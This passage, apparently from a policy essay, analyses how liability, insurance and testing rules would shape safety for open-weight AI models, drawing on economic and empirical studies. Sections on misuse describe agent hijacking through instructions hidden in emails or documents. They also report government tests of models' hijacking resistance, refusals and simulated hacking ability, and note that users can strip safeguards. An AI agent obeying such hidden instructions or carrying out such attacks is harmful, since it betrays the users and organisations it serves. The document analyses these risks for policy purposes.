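If the deployer can't pay in full, the law could make the developer cover the shortfall. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) studies this rule for products such as guns and cars, whose users may injure other people. Hay and Spier assume that the maker and the user can both reduce the risk, that makers compete on price and safety, and that users can see how safe a product is before buying it. For open-weight models, the developer is the maker, the deployer is the user, and the patient is the person who may be injured.

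When users can pay for all the harm they cause, it is best to hold only them liable. They then take proper care and pay extra for a safer product, so makers supply one. They also stop using a product that is worth less to them than its full cost, including the harm. This is the strongest theoretical argument for deployer liability, but it depends on deployers being able to pay and to judge a model's safety.

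When users can't pay, Hay and Spier find that backup liability is the best form of strict liability, as long as users have the same wealth and are equally likely to cause harm. In the example, the chatbot firm would pay the first $1 million of a claim and the developer the other $9 million. Suppose the developer could cut the risk from 5% to 1% by spending $100,000 a year per customer on improving the model. Its expected liability would fall by $360,000 per customer, so it would make the improvement.

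The developer would then have to charge $190,000 to cover the $100,000 improvement and the $90,000 it still expects to pay in damages. The deployer would also expect to pay $10,000 in damages itself, so its total cost would be $200,000, which is the full cost to society of the improvement and the remaining harm. A firm whose chatbot was worth less than that would shut it down. But the deployer would itself still take too little care, because it would have only $1 million to lose.

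Backup liability can fail when some users are more dangerous than others. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine buyers in a hundred cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The hundredth causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. No buyer could pay for any harm, and the maker can't tell the buyers apart.

If only users are liable, the price is $10, everyone buys, and society gains $296.02 for every hundred buyers. Under backup liability, the maker expects to pay an average of $3 in damages per sale, so it has to charge $13. The harmless buyers then leave, the price rises to $310 to cover the damages expected from the only buyer left, and society's gain falls to one cent.

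The harmless buyers could be firms whose chatbots book appointments, and the dangerous buyers could be firms whose chatbots assess chest pain. A closed vendor might avoid the problem by charging medical customers more. The result also depends on which group is more sensitive to price. If the dangerous buyers leave first when the price rises, backup liability works better than user-only liability.

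Backup liability causes another problem when users differ in wealth. Users that can pay their own damages don't want to pay a price that also covers what other users can't pay. Makers therefore attract solvent users with a product so safe, and so expensive to make, that insolvent users prefer the ordinary one. Solvent users end up with more safety than is worth its cost. Backup liability is still better if enough users are insolvent, but user-only liability is better if most can pay. A model used mainly by hospital groups might need a different rule from one used mainly by start-ups.

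Hay and Spier leave out the cost of litigation, which was the main burden on DuPont after Vitek's bankruptcy. They also ask how far up the supply chain responsibility should go. The Oklahoma City bomber used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck, and it is not obvious which suppliers, if any, should have paid. A legislature would have to answer a similar question about a model's modifier, host and developer.

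### Two models of the AI supply chain

Rules for deployers also affect how much safety work developers do. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak safety standard applied only to deployers can make products less safe, while Tsoy finds that it never does.

In Laufer and colleagues' economic model, a developer makes an AI model safe to some degree, and a deployer then makes it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product. The two companies agree how to split the revenue before either starts work. The table applies the economic model's formulas to a simple case in which revenue equals the product's final safety, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the companies split the revenue equally.

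| | No standard | Deployer's product must reach 0.40 | Developer must reach 0.30 and deployer 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Safety added by the deployer | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Deployer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Without a safety standard, the developer does its share of the safety work because nobody else would do it if the developer stopped. Under a standard of 0.40, the deployer must reach 0.40 even if the developer does nothing. The developer therefore stops work, which loses it 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The deployer stays in business with almost no profit, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the standard.

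A standard above 0.50 could not have this effect, because it would require more than the companies were already achieving. Standards for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each company wants the other to do more and the standards let each rely on the other's work.

Tsoy models a provider that invests in safety and then negotiates fees with several competing firms for access to its AI model. In this setting, a weak standard for the firms has no effect, while a strict one raises overall safety without reducing the provider's investment, unless it is so strict that firms stop using the AI model.

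The timing of the negotiation probably explains most of the difference. Suppose a standard requires safety work that would cost each deployer $100,000, and the provider has already done $40,000 worth of it. In Tsoy's model, each deployer saves $40,000 and, if the two sides have equal bargaining power, pays $20,000 of that to the provider in higher fees. With 50 deployers, the provider earns an extra $1 million. If the two sides had instead agreed in advance to split the revenue, the provider would earn nothing extra, because the final product would be just as safe and bring in the same revenue if the deployers did all the work.

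Tsoy attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. Costs seem less important, since both Tsoy and Laufer's team expect their main results to hold under some other cost assumptions. A closed vendor that sets a new price for each new model looks more like Tsoy's provider, while a developer with a long-term revenue-sharing agreement is closer to the developer Laufer and colleagues describe.

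Both papers mainly study minimum standards, and deployer liability resembles a minimum standard only under negligence, where a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts set a low standard of care for deployers, developers might do less safety work, as Laufer and colleagues predict. Under strict liability, a deployer benefits from every reduction in risk, so it has a reason to pay for a safer model even if it already meets the standard. Tsoy finds that higher fines for accidents generally increase total investment in safety, although they reduce profits. But this assumes that deployers pay, and a judgment-proof deployer would offer less for a safer model. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

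### When the developer charges nothing

Makers in Hay and Spier's model and the provider in Tsoy's both recover their costs from customers. In Hay and Spier's model, the price must cover the cost of safety plus the maker's expected liability. In Tsoy's, moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider only raises the provider's fees, and everyone's profits and investment in safety stay the same.

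Developers of free weights charge no fees, so they can't use fees to recover what they spend on safety or liability. This is an inference from the two models, not a finding of either paper. Tsoy discusses open weights only briefly, as an alternative to a paid provider, and expects total investment in safety to be lower when firms use them, because no provider does safety work that benefits all the firms.

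A safer model might bring more customers to the developer's hosting service, but competing hosts can offer the same weights, so the developer keeps only part of that benefit.

Under backup liability, the developer in the earlier example would still expect to pay $90,000 a year for each deployer after improving its model. If it gained only $20,000 from each one, it would keep the weights private. Improving a free model costs the same however many firms use it, but the liability grows with each new deployer, and the developer can't limit how many there are.

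If the developer released the weights anyway, backup liability would still give it a reason to make them safer. But the liability would no longer discourage uses that do more harm than good, because the deployer would pay nothing for the model and only $10,000 a year in expected damages, far less than the harm it might cause.

Backup liability costs the developer less if deployers can pay more themselves. If each deployer could pay $8 million of a $10 million claim, the developer's expected cost would fall from $90,000 to $20,000 per deployer, which is about what it gains from the release in this example. A legislature could also make hosts the backup, since they charge fees and could pass on the cost. Hosts would then have a reason to offer well-tested versions. Host liability would not cover firms that run the weights on their own machines.

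### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Governments could require deployers to buy liability insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both can make firms more careful, but can also shut out firms with few assets whose products are worth having.

In the example, insurance for the full $10 million would cost at least $500,000 a year without the nurses and $100,000 with them. An insurer that could check whether the firm employed the nurses could offer a discount of up to $400,000, and the firm would hire them. If the insurer couldn't check, it would charge the same premium either way. The firm would have even less reason to be careful than before, because the insurer would also cover the $1 million the firm used to risk.

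A minimum asset requirement could be lower than the possible harm. Requiring $2.5 million would be enough to make the nurses worthwhile, but it would exclude every firm with less, however useful its product. Trout notes that economic theory tends to favour asset requirements when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident will be. Having nurses check answers makes an accident less likely, while limiting how many patients use a new version before anyone has reviewed the results makes an accident less serious.

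Hay and Spier warn that compulsory insurance for users would not by itself lead makers to design safer products. It might if insurers charged deployers less for using a safer model, because deployers would then be willing to pay for one. But if the weights are free, that money would go to hosts and modifiers, not to the original developer.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can make firms careless because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout examines when insurers do enough to prevent harm to outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect their customers, adjust premiums, refuse cover or pay for safety research. In one study, American drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find.

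According to Trout, insurers make the most effort when they have a few large customers and could lose a lot on each. Specialised insurers tend to do better than general ones, as do mutuals, which are owned by their customers. Small businesses usually get standard policies and little individual attention, because inspecting each one would cost too much.

Insurers also need clear and stable law. If liability depends on details that lawyers can dispute, fighting claims may be cheaper than preventing injuries. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who helped keep damaging information hidden. Trout therefore favours clear, strict liability. Under negligence, a dominant insurer benefits if its customers meet the usual industry standard but has less reason to fund research that would raise it.

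Most chatbot deployers do not fit this description, because they are numerous and varied, and many are small. Trout expects little from a law requiring many developers and deployers to buy moderate cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete for customers, do little to assess risks in advance, and use claims to learn which customers were dangerous. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

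He would instead require a few leading developers to hold at least $2 billion of insurance for specific catastrophes, and would not let them get it from their own subsidiaries. Although he works for AIUC, he rejects the option that would create the most customers for AI insurers.

The insurance requirement that Trout prefers would not help the patient with chest pain, whose injury is far too small to count as a catastrophe. If the requirement applied to a developer that released its weights for free, the developer would have to pay the premium out of other income. The broader law might do little to prevent injuries, but it would leave more money to compensate patients.

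### Suing the developer afterwards

A deployer that has paid for harm caused by a fault in the model could try to recover the money from the developer. If this worked well, developers would pay for faults in training and deployers for their own mistakes.

Contracts often prevent a deployer that has paid for harm from recovering the money from the model's developer. For example, Google requires an indemnity from users of its medical models, and closed vendors cap their liability in their terms. Open licences usually provide the model without any warranty, and a deployer that sues may lack the evidence about training data it needs to win.

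Insolvency limits these suits too. A deployer that can pay only $1 million of a $10 million claim may be able to recover only that $1 million from the developer, who then avoids paying the other $9 million. Improving the model would then save the developer $40,000 a year per deployer, too little to justify the $100,000 the improvement costs. The deployer's right to sue therefore can't replace backup liability.

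The right to sue the developer would be more useful if deployers had insurance. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue. It could then seek the full $10 million, and it would have more money and expertise to spend on the case than a small chatbot firm. An insurer that handled claims from many deployers might also notice that the claims all involved the same model. But an insurer would normally have no more rights than its customer, so a licence that protected the developer from the deployer's claims could also block the insurer's.

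A foreign developer may have plenty of money but be impossible to collect from, a problem that Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish from insolvency. An American deployer could win a judgment against a Chinese developer and collect nothing. Backup liability would fail for the same reason.

Legislators could require deployers to carry more insurance when nobody can make the model's developer pay. Insurers would probably charge more to cover such a model because they would have little hope of recovering their money from the developer, so deployers would have to weigh the higher premium against the model's price and performance. The rule could also cover deployers who use a model from an American volunteer project with no assets.

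## What deployer liability does for safety

Insurance can compensate an injured person without making the product safer. Whether deployer liability also prevents harm depends on who causes the harm and how large it is. A company whose chatbot gives a patient bad advice can be identified and has some money, so the threat of damages can change how it behaves. Someone who downloads a model to break into a hospital's computers will try to avoid being identified or sued, so that threat is less likely to deter them. An attack that shut down hospitals across a country could cost more than any deployer or developer could pay.

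The most useful evidence is about accidents, and comes from small aircraft and childbirth.

### Pilots who lost the right to sue

Before 1994, Americans could sue the manufacturer of a small plane no matter how old it was. This was a heavy burden on manufacturers because the average small plane was more than 24 years old, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Cessna and Beech stopped production, and Piper went bankrupt. Congress then passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred claims against the manufacturer once a plane with fewer than 20 seats turned 18 years old. About two-thirds of small planes were already that old.

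*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses the Act to test whether owners and pilots take more care when they can no longer recover their losses from the maker. A change in liability usually affects both the product and its users, so the two effects are hard to separate. Here the makers had designed the planes at least 18 years earlier, so a sudden improvement in safety had to come from the people who owned and flew them.

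The study followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and used difference-in-differences to compare planes above and below the age limit, controlling for age, model and year of manufacture. After the Act, the yearly chance of an accident for a plane over the limit fell by about 11%, from roughly 0.74% to 0.66%. The drop was almost the same for planes that turned 18 in later years. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. The reduction is 13.6% in their final version, published in 2012, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution.

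Owners retired old planes sooner, and pilots flew much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. To measure other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at crashes that investigators blamed only on the weather, since those planes should be fairly typical of the whole fleet. The pilots in these crashes were more likely than before to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

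Whether serious crashes became rarer is less certain. The 2008 version found a fall only in minor accidents, which was so large that Helland and Tabarrok did not fully believe it. The 2012 version also found fewer major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a similar overall reduction, but not a statistically significant one. Part of the safety gain also came from people flying less, which is itself a drawback.

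Old planes are like released weights in that the maker can't redesign them, but the user still decides when and how to use them. A chatbot firm that behaved like the pilots might retire an outdated model, stop offering advice at night when no nurse is on duty, and check the product more often.

But pilots had much stronger reasons to be careful than a chatbot firm does. They could lose their own planes and their own lives, and the Act only took away their compensation. A chatbot firm puts other people at risk, and it bears the loss only if a patient notices the mistake, sues and wins, and the firm can pay. Pilots are also trained, and Helland and Tabarrok warn that their results may not apply to products with less regulation and less safety information.

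The Act also kept makers liable for the first 18 years of a plane's life. A rule that made only deployers liable would free developers from liability from the day of release, and the aviation study provides no evidence on how that would affect the design of new products. A closer equivalent to the Act would hold developers liable for each release for a limited time, presumably much less than 18 years.

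Such a rule could discourage updates. AVweb's *GARA* describes a federal appeals court ruling that a flight manual is part of the aircraft, so revising it can restart the 18-year period. If the same logic applied to AI, a developer might hesitate to correct an old model's documentation.

### Joint liability and childbirth

Under joint liability, an American hospital may have to pay the full damages for a doctor's mistake because one of its nurses was also partly at fault. In many states, a defendant must now usually bear at least half of the blame before it has to pay everything.

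In *First Do No Harm?* (2006; journal version 2008), Currie and MacLeod studied how state limits on joint liability affected births between 1989 and 2001. They expected doctors to take more care if hospitals shared less of the cost of doctors' mistakes. After states introduced the limits, caesarean sections fell by about 7% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, fell by 13%. The rate of complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, did not change.

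Caps on damages for pain and suffering had the opposite effect, raising caesareans by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%. Caesareans pay doctors roughly twice as much as ordinary deliveries, so doctors with less to fear from lawsuits may perform more of them. Neither reform had a clear effect on Apgar scores, which rate a baby's condition just after birth.

The result for caesareans has not held up well. *Do tort reforms impact the incidence of birth by cesarean section?* (2017) traces it to an unstated assumption about births with no recorded method of delivery. Among the 98.4% of births with a confirmed method, the effects were insignificant.

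The result for complications has more support. A study of hospital records by Iizuka, described in the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, also found fewer preventable complications after limits on joint liability. But Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between malpractice reforms or insurance premiums and four kinds of bad birth outcome. They suspect that liability leads obstetricians to take more precautions than are worthwhile.

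A rich AI developer could be in the same position as the hospital. If patients could collect all their damages from Google, a small chatbot firm might worry less about its own mistakes, and making the firm pay its own share could lead it to take more care. However, a small firm can close, while a doctor has a career and a reputation to protect. The hospitals also remained liable for their own share of the blame, whereas developers would not be liable for theirs under a rule that covered only deployers.

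### When one careful party is enough

*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) explains why the best way to divide liability depends on how the parties' precautions work together. The table gives the harm in two invented cases. In both, there is no harm if both companies are careful.

| | Either company's care is nearly enough | Both companies' care is needed |
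|---|---|---|
| Only the developer is careless | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the deployer is careless | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Both are careless | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Chest pain may belong in the left column, since the developer can train the model to recognise the danger or the deployer can send every patient who reports it to a nurse. If both are careless and split the damages equally, each pays $50,000, although either could have prevented $90,000 of harm by being careful. Making the deployer pay all the damages would give it enough reason to take care.

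An emergency alert may belong in the right column, because the model has to detect the emergency and the deployer's software has to pass the alert to a doctor. The deployer's care prevents harm here only if the developer is careful too. Holding the deployer alone liable would work only if the deployer could persuade the developer to improve the model or could find a better one.

Carvell and colleagues conclude that theory cannot predict whether limits on joint liability will lead to more accidents or fewer. In US data from 1981 to 2004, accidental deaths fell after states adopted such limits, mainly among young children and the elderly. The figures exclude car crashes and illegal drug overdoses. An earlier study by Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that study's inclusion of overdoses.

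Together, these studies make it plausible that liable deployers would take more care. They provide much less evidence about firms that can't pay damages or can't judge the product they use.

### Misuse by people who hide

Some attackers work through a deployer's product. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the AI agent that reads it follows them. A clinic whose agent leaked patients' records this way would be easy to sue, so liability would give the clinic a reason to limit what the agent can do and to choose a model that resists hijacking.

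Open-weight models differ in how well they resist hijacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the closed American ones.

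Other attackers download the weights and run the model themselves. They are then the deployers, so deployer liability adds almost nothing to the criminal law. Damages are unlikely to deter someone willing to risk prison, especially someone who expects never to be found. Gomes (2026) similarly observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that liability gives commercial companies an incentive but does not affect non-commercial misuse.

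Open weights are particularly exposed to this kind of misuse because users can remove their safeguards and developers can't recall released copies.

The danger depends partly on how capable open-weight models are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best one, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Earlier tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months for models available by June, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

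A few months' delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. But open-weight models can already be used for serious attacks. In a report listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

In July, the British and American governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a threat to small, poorly protected companies more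 than to well-defended ones.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model never refused hacking or biology tasks from the non-profit SaferAI. Differences in how the testers worded their tasks may explain much of the disagreement.

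These results do not measure how much extra harm open weights cause. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that this harm should be measured against what an attacker could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. They found too little research to make that comparison for most kinds of misuse. The 2026 tests give more reason to worry about hacking, but they measure what models can do, not how many attacks would fail without them.

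Deployer liability could reduce this kind of misuse only indirectly, if lower demand led developers to release fewer models. It could also lead them to release more, since they would face fewer lawsuits. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the institutes reported that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking. A rule that made only deployers liable would have given Moonshot no legal reason to delay the release.

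### Harm that nobody can pay for

Suppose a deployer's AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that much each year to remove the risk. A deployer with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5,000 a year, which gives it almost no reason to reduce the risk. Even a developer with $10 billion would expect to lose only $1 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

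Making the developer liable therefore helps, but even backup liability fails when the harm exceeds the combined assets of the deployer and the developer. Damages also come after the disaster, when some claimants may be dead and the company may no longer exist. These limits are a strong argument for testing the most capable models before release, whatever rule applies to ordinary accidents.

Some very large harms, however, are made up of many small ones. If a flaw in a popular model caused $1 million of harm at each of 10,000 companies, the total would be $10 billion. No single deployer could pay that, but many could pay their own $1 million share. Expecting to pay it would give each of them a reason to limit the model's permissions and keep a way to switch it off. Deployer liability can therefore help prevent a widespread failure more easily than it can help prevent one enormous attack.

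Even then, each deployer would consider only its own product. It would have no reason to worry that thousands of other firms had chosen the same model, although that is why the failure would be so hard for hospitals, insurers and courts to cope with.

### Can outsiders make open models safer?

Defenders of open weights argue that releasing weights helps people find faults in models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need weights for several kinds of safety and security work, including attempts to understand how a model reaches its answers. Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment after a closed vendor would have retired the model. AISI uses open weights for some of its research.

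Government testers could examine a model more fully when they could download its weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, where it could test the model's general abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking. The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public and could run only a limited set of tests because of how it was hosted.

But researchers can also study closed models if the developers cooperate. CAISI tested several American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Outsiders need no permission to study open weights, though, so the developer can't choose who studies the model or stop a test that might produce embarrassing results.

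Fixing a flaw discovered this way is harder. The vendor of a closed model can correct it for every customer, while an open developer can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. Open developers also see less of how people use their models, as Kapoor and colleagues note, so they may learn about accidents later. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers as well as defenders.

Openness is therefore most useful for safety when someone inspects the model before many people depend on it and deployers can act on the results. Deployer liability encourages deployers to act on those results. It also leaves researchers free to study any weights that developers still release.

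### Is the replacement safer?

A firm that stops using an open-weight model because of liability has to replace it with something else, such as a closed model whose vendor offers monitoring and quick fixes. These services help prevent misuse, but the firms most likely to switch are law-abiding ones that would not have misused the open-weight model anyway. For ordinary accidents, the benefit of switching depends on whether the vendor monitors for errors such as bad medical advice as well as for criminal use.

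Concentration also carries the risk that many deployers fail at once. Suppose 100 clinics each have a 1% chance a year of a failure that gives 1,000 patients bad advice. If the clinics use unrelated models, an average of one clinic will fail each year. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, 100,000 patients will get bad advice in about one year out of 100, and none will in the other years. The average number of patients affected is the same, but a failure at every clinic at once can overwhelm hospitals and cause more damages than anyone can pay.

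Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights reduce this danger because firms can adapt them in different ways. This helps less if thousands of versions descend from the same model and share its faults. But a firm that holds the weights still decides when to change versions. A closed vendor's update can fix every clinic's chatbot at once, but it can also introduce a fault that no clinic had a chance to catch.

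Hosts combine some of these advantages. They know which models they run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them to monitor use. A host can withdraw a faulty version from all its customers, who can then move to another model. However, a model may behave differently on a host's machines. CAISI warns that testing the same model through an online service could give different results, especially for safeguards and security, so a deployer would need to test the service it uses.

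Liability could also lead firms to choose safer open-weight models, much as the medical devices introduced after lawsuits seemed safer than earlier ones. Firms do have a choice, since CAISI found that models differ in their resistance to hijacking. But retraining a model can remove its safety advantage, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that standard tests often miss the change.

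Hidden use is the worst outcome for safety. Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering supervised alternatives would push people towards unapproved tools and foreign providers. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey covered company bans rather than liability and did not single out open weights, but it suggests that forbidding a useful tool often fails to stop people from using it.

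A small amount of hidden use could cancel the benefits of the other changes. Suppose 100 firms run an openly acknowledged chatbot with a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident, which makes two accidents a year. After the law changes, some move to a monitored service, some return to telephone advice and some hide what they do (all figures are invented):

| What firms do | Accident risk per firm | Firms, if few hide | Accidents | Firms, if more hide | Accidents |
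|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a monitored service | 1% | 60 | 0.60 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Return to telephone advice | 1.5% | 30 | 0.45 | 30 | 0.45 |
| Hide their use | 6% | 10 | 0.60 | 20 | 1.20 |
| Total | | 100 | 1.65 | 100 | 2.15 |

With ten firms hiding, accidents fall by about a sixth. With 20, they rise above the original two a year, even though half of all firms have moved to a service that is twice as safe. The result depends heavily on the 6% figure, and nobody has measured the real figure. It could be lower if, for instance, employees used the hidden chatbot only for drafts they checked.

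### Asking a free supplier for safety documents

A liable deployer has good reasons to want documentation such as test results, which can help it choose a model, satisfy an insurer and persuade a court that it was careful. A prospective buyer can refuse to pay until the vendor provides this documentation, but someone who downloads free weights has no payment to withhold and often no contact with the developer.

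Developers' safety practices vary widely. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before deciding that it was safe to release. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but said that Z.ai had published no results of its own on the model's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability.

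A firm that switches to a closed vendor for better documentation may not get it. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index in which developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones.

Deployers have the most influence over developers that need their business, such as those that sell hosting. Large hosts have more influence than individual clinics, particularly where the licence requires the host to sign an agreement with the developer. The host could ask for test results as part of that agreement and pass them on to its customers.

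Deployers can also test the weights without the developer's help. If a thorough test of medical advice cost $200,000, a hundred clinics could share it for $2,000 each. Each clinic would prefer to let the others pay and then read the results, so a professional association, an insurer or the government might have to organise the test. Testing could not replace the developer's knowledge of the training data.

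Developers that are also liable may refuse to publish safety documents because these can become evidence against them. Protecting developers from lawsuits might make them more open, but it would also reduce the legal risk of publishing nothing. A law could avoid this problem by protecting only developers that publish specified test results.

Some developers do safety work without pressure from liable deployers. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Liable deployers would probably ask for different work. A clinic that is liable for a model's bad advice wants to know how often the model misses a heart attack and how easily an attacker can hijack it. The clinic has little reason to ask whether the same weights would help a stranger attack a power station,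 because it would never have to pay for the damage.
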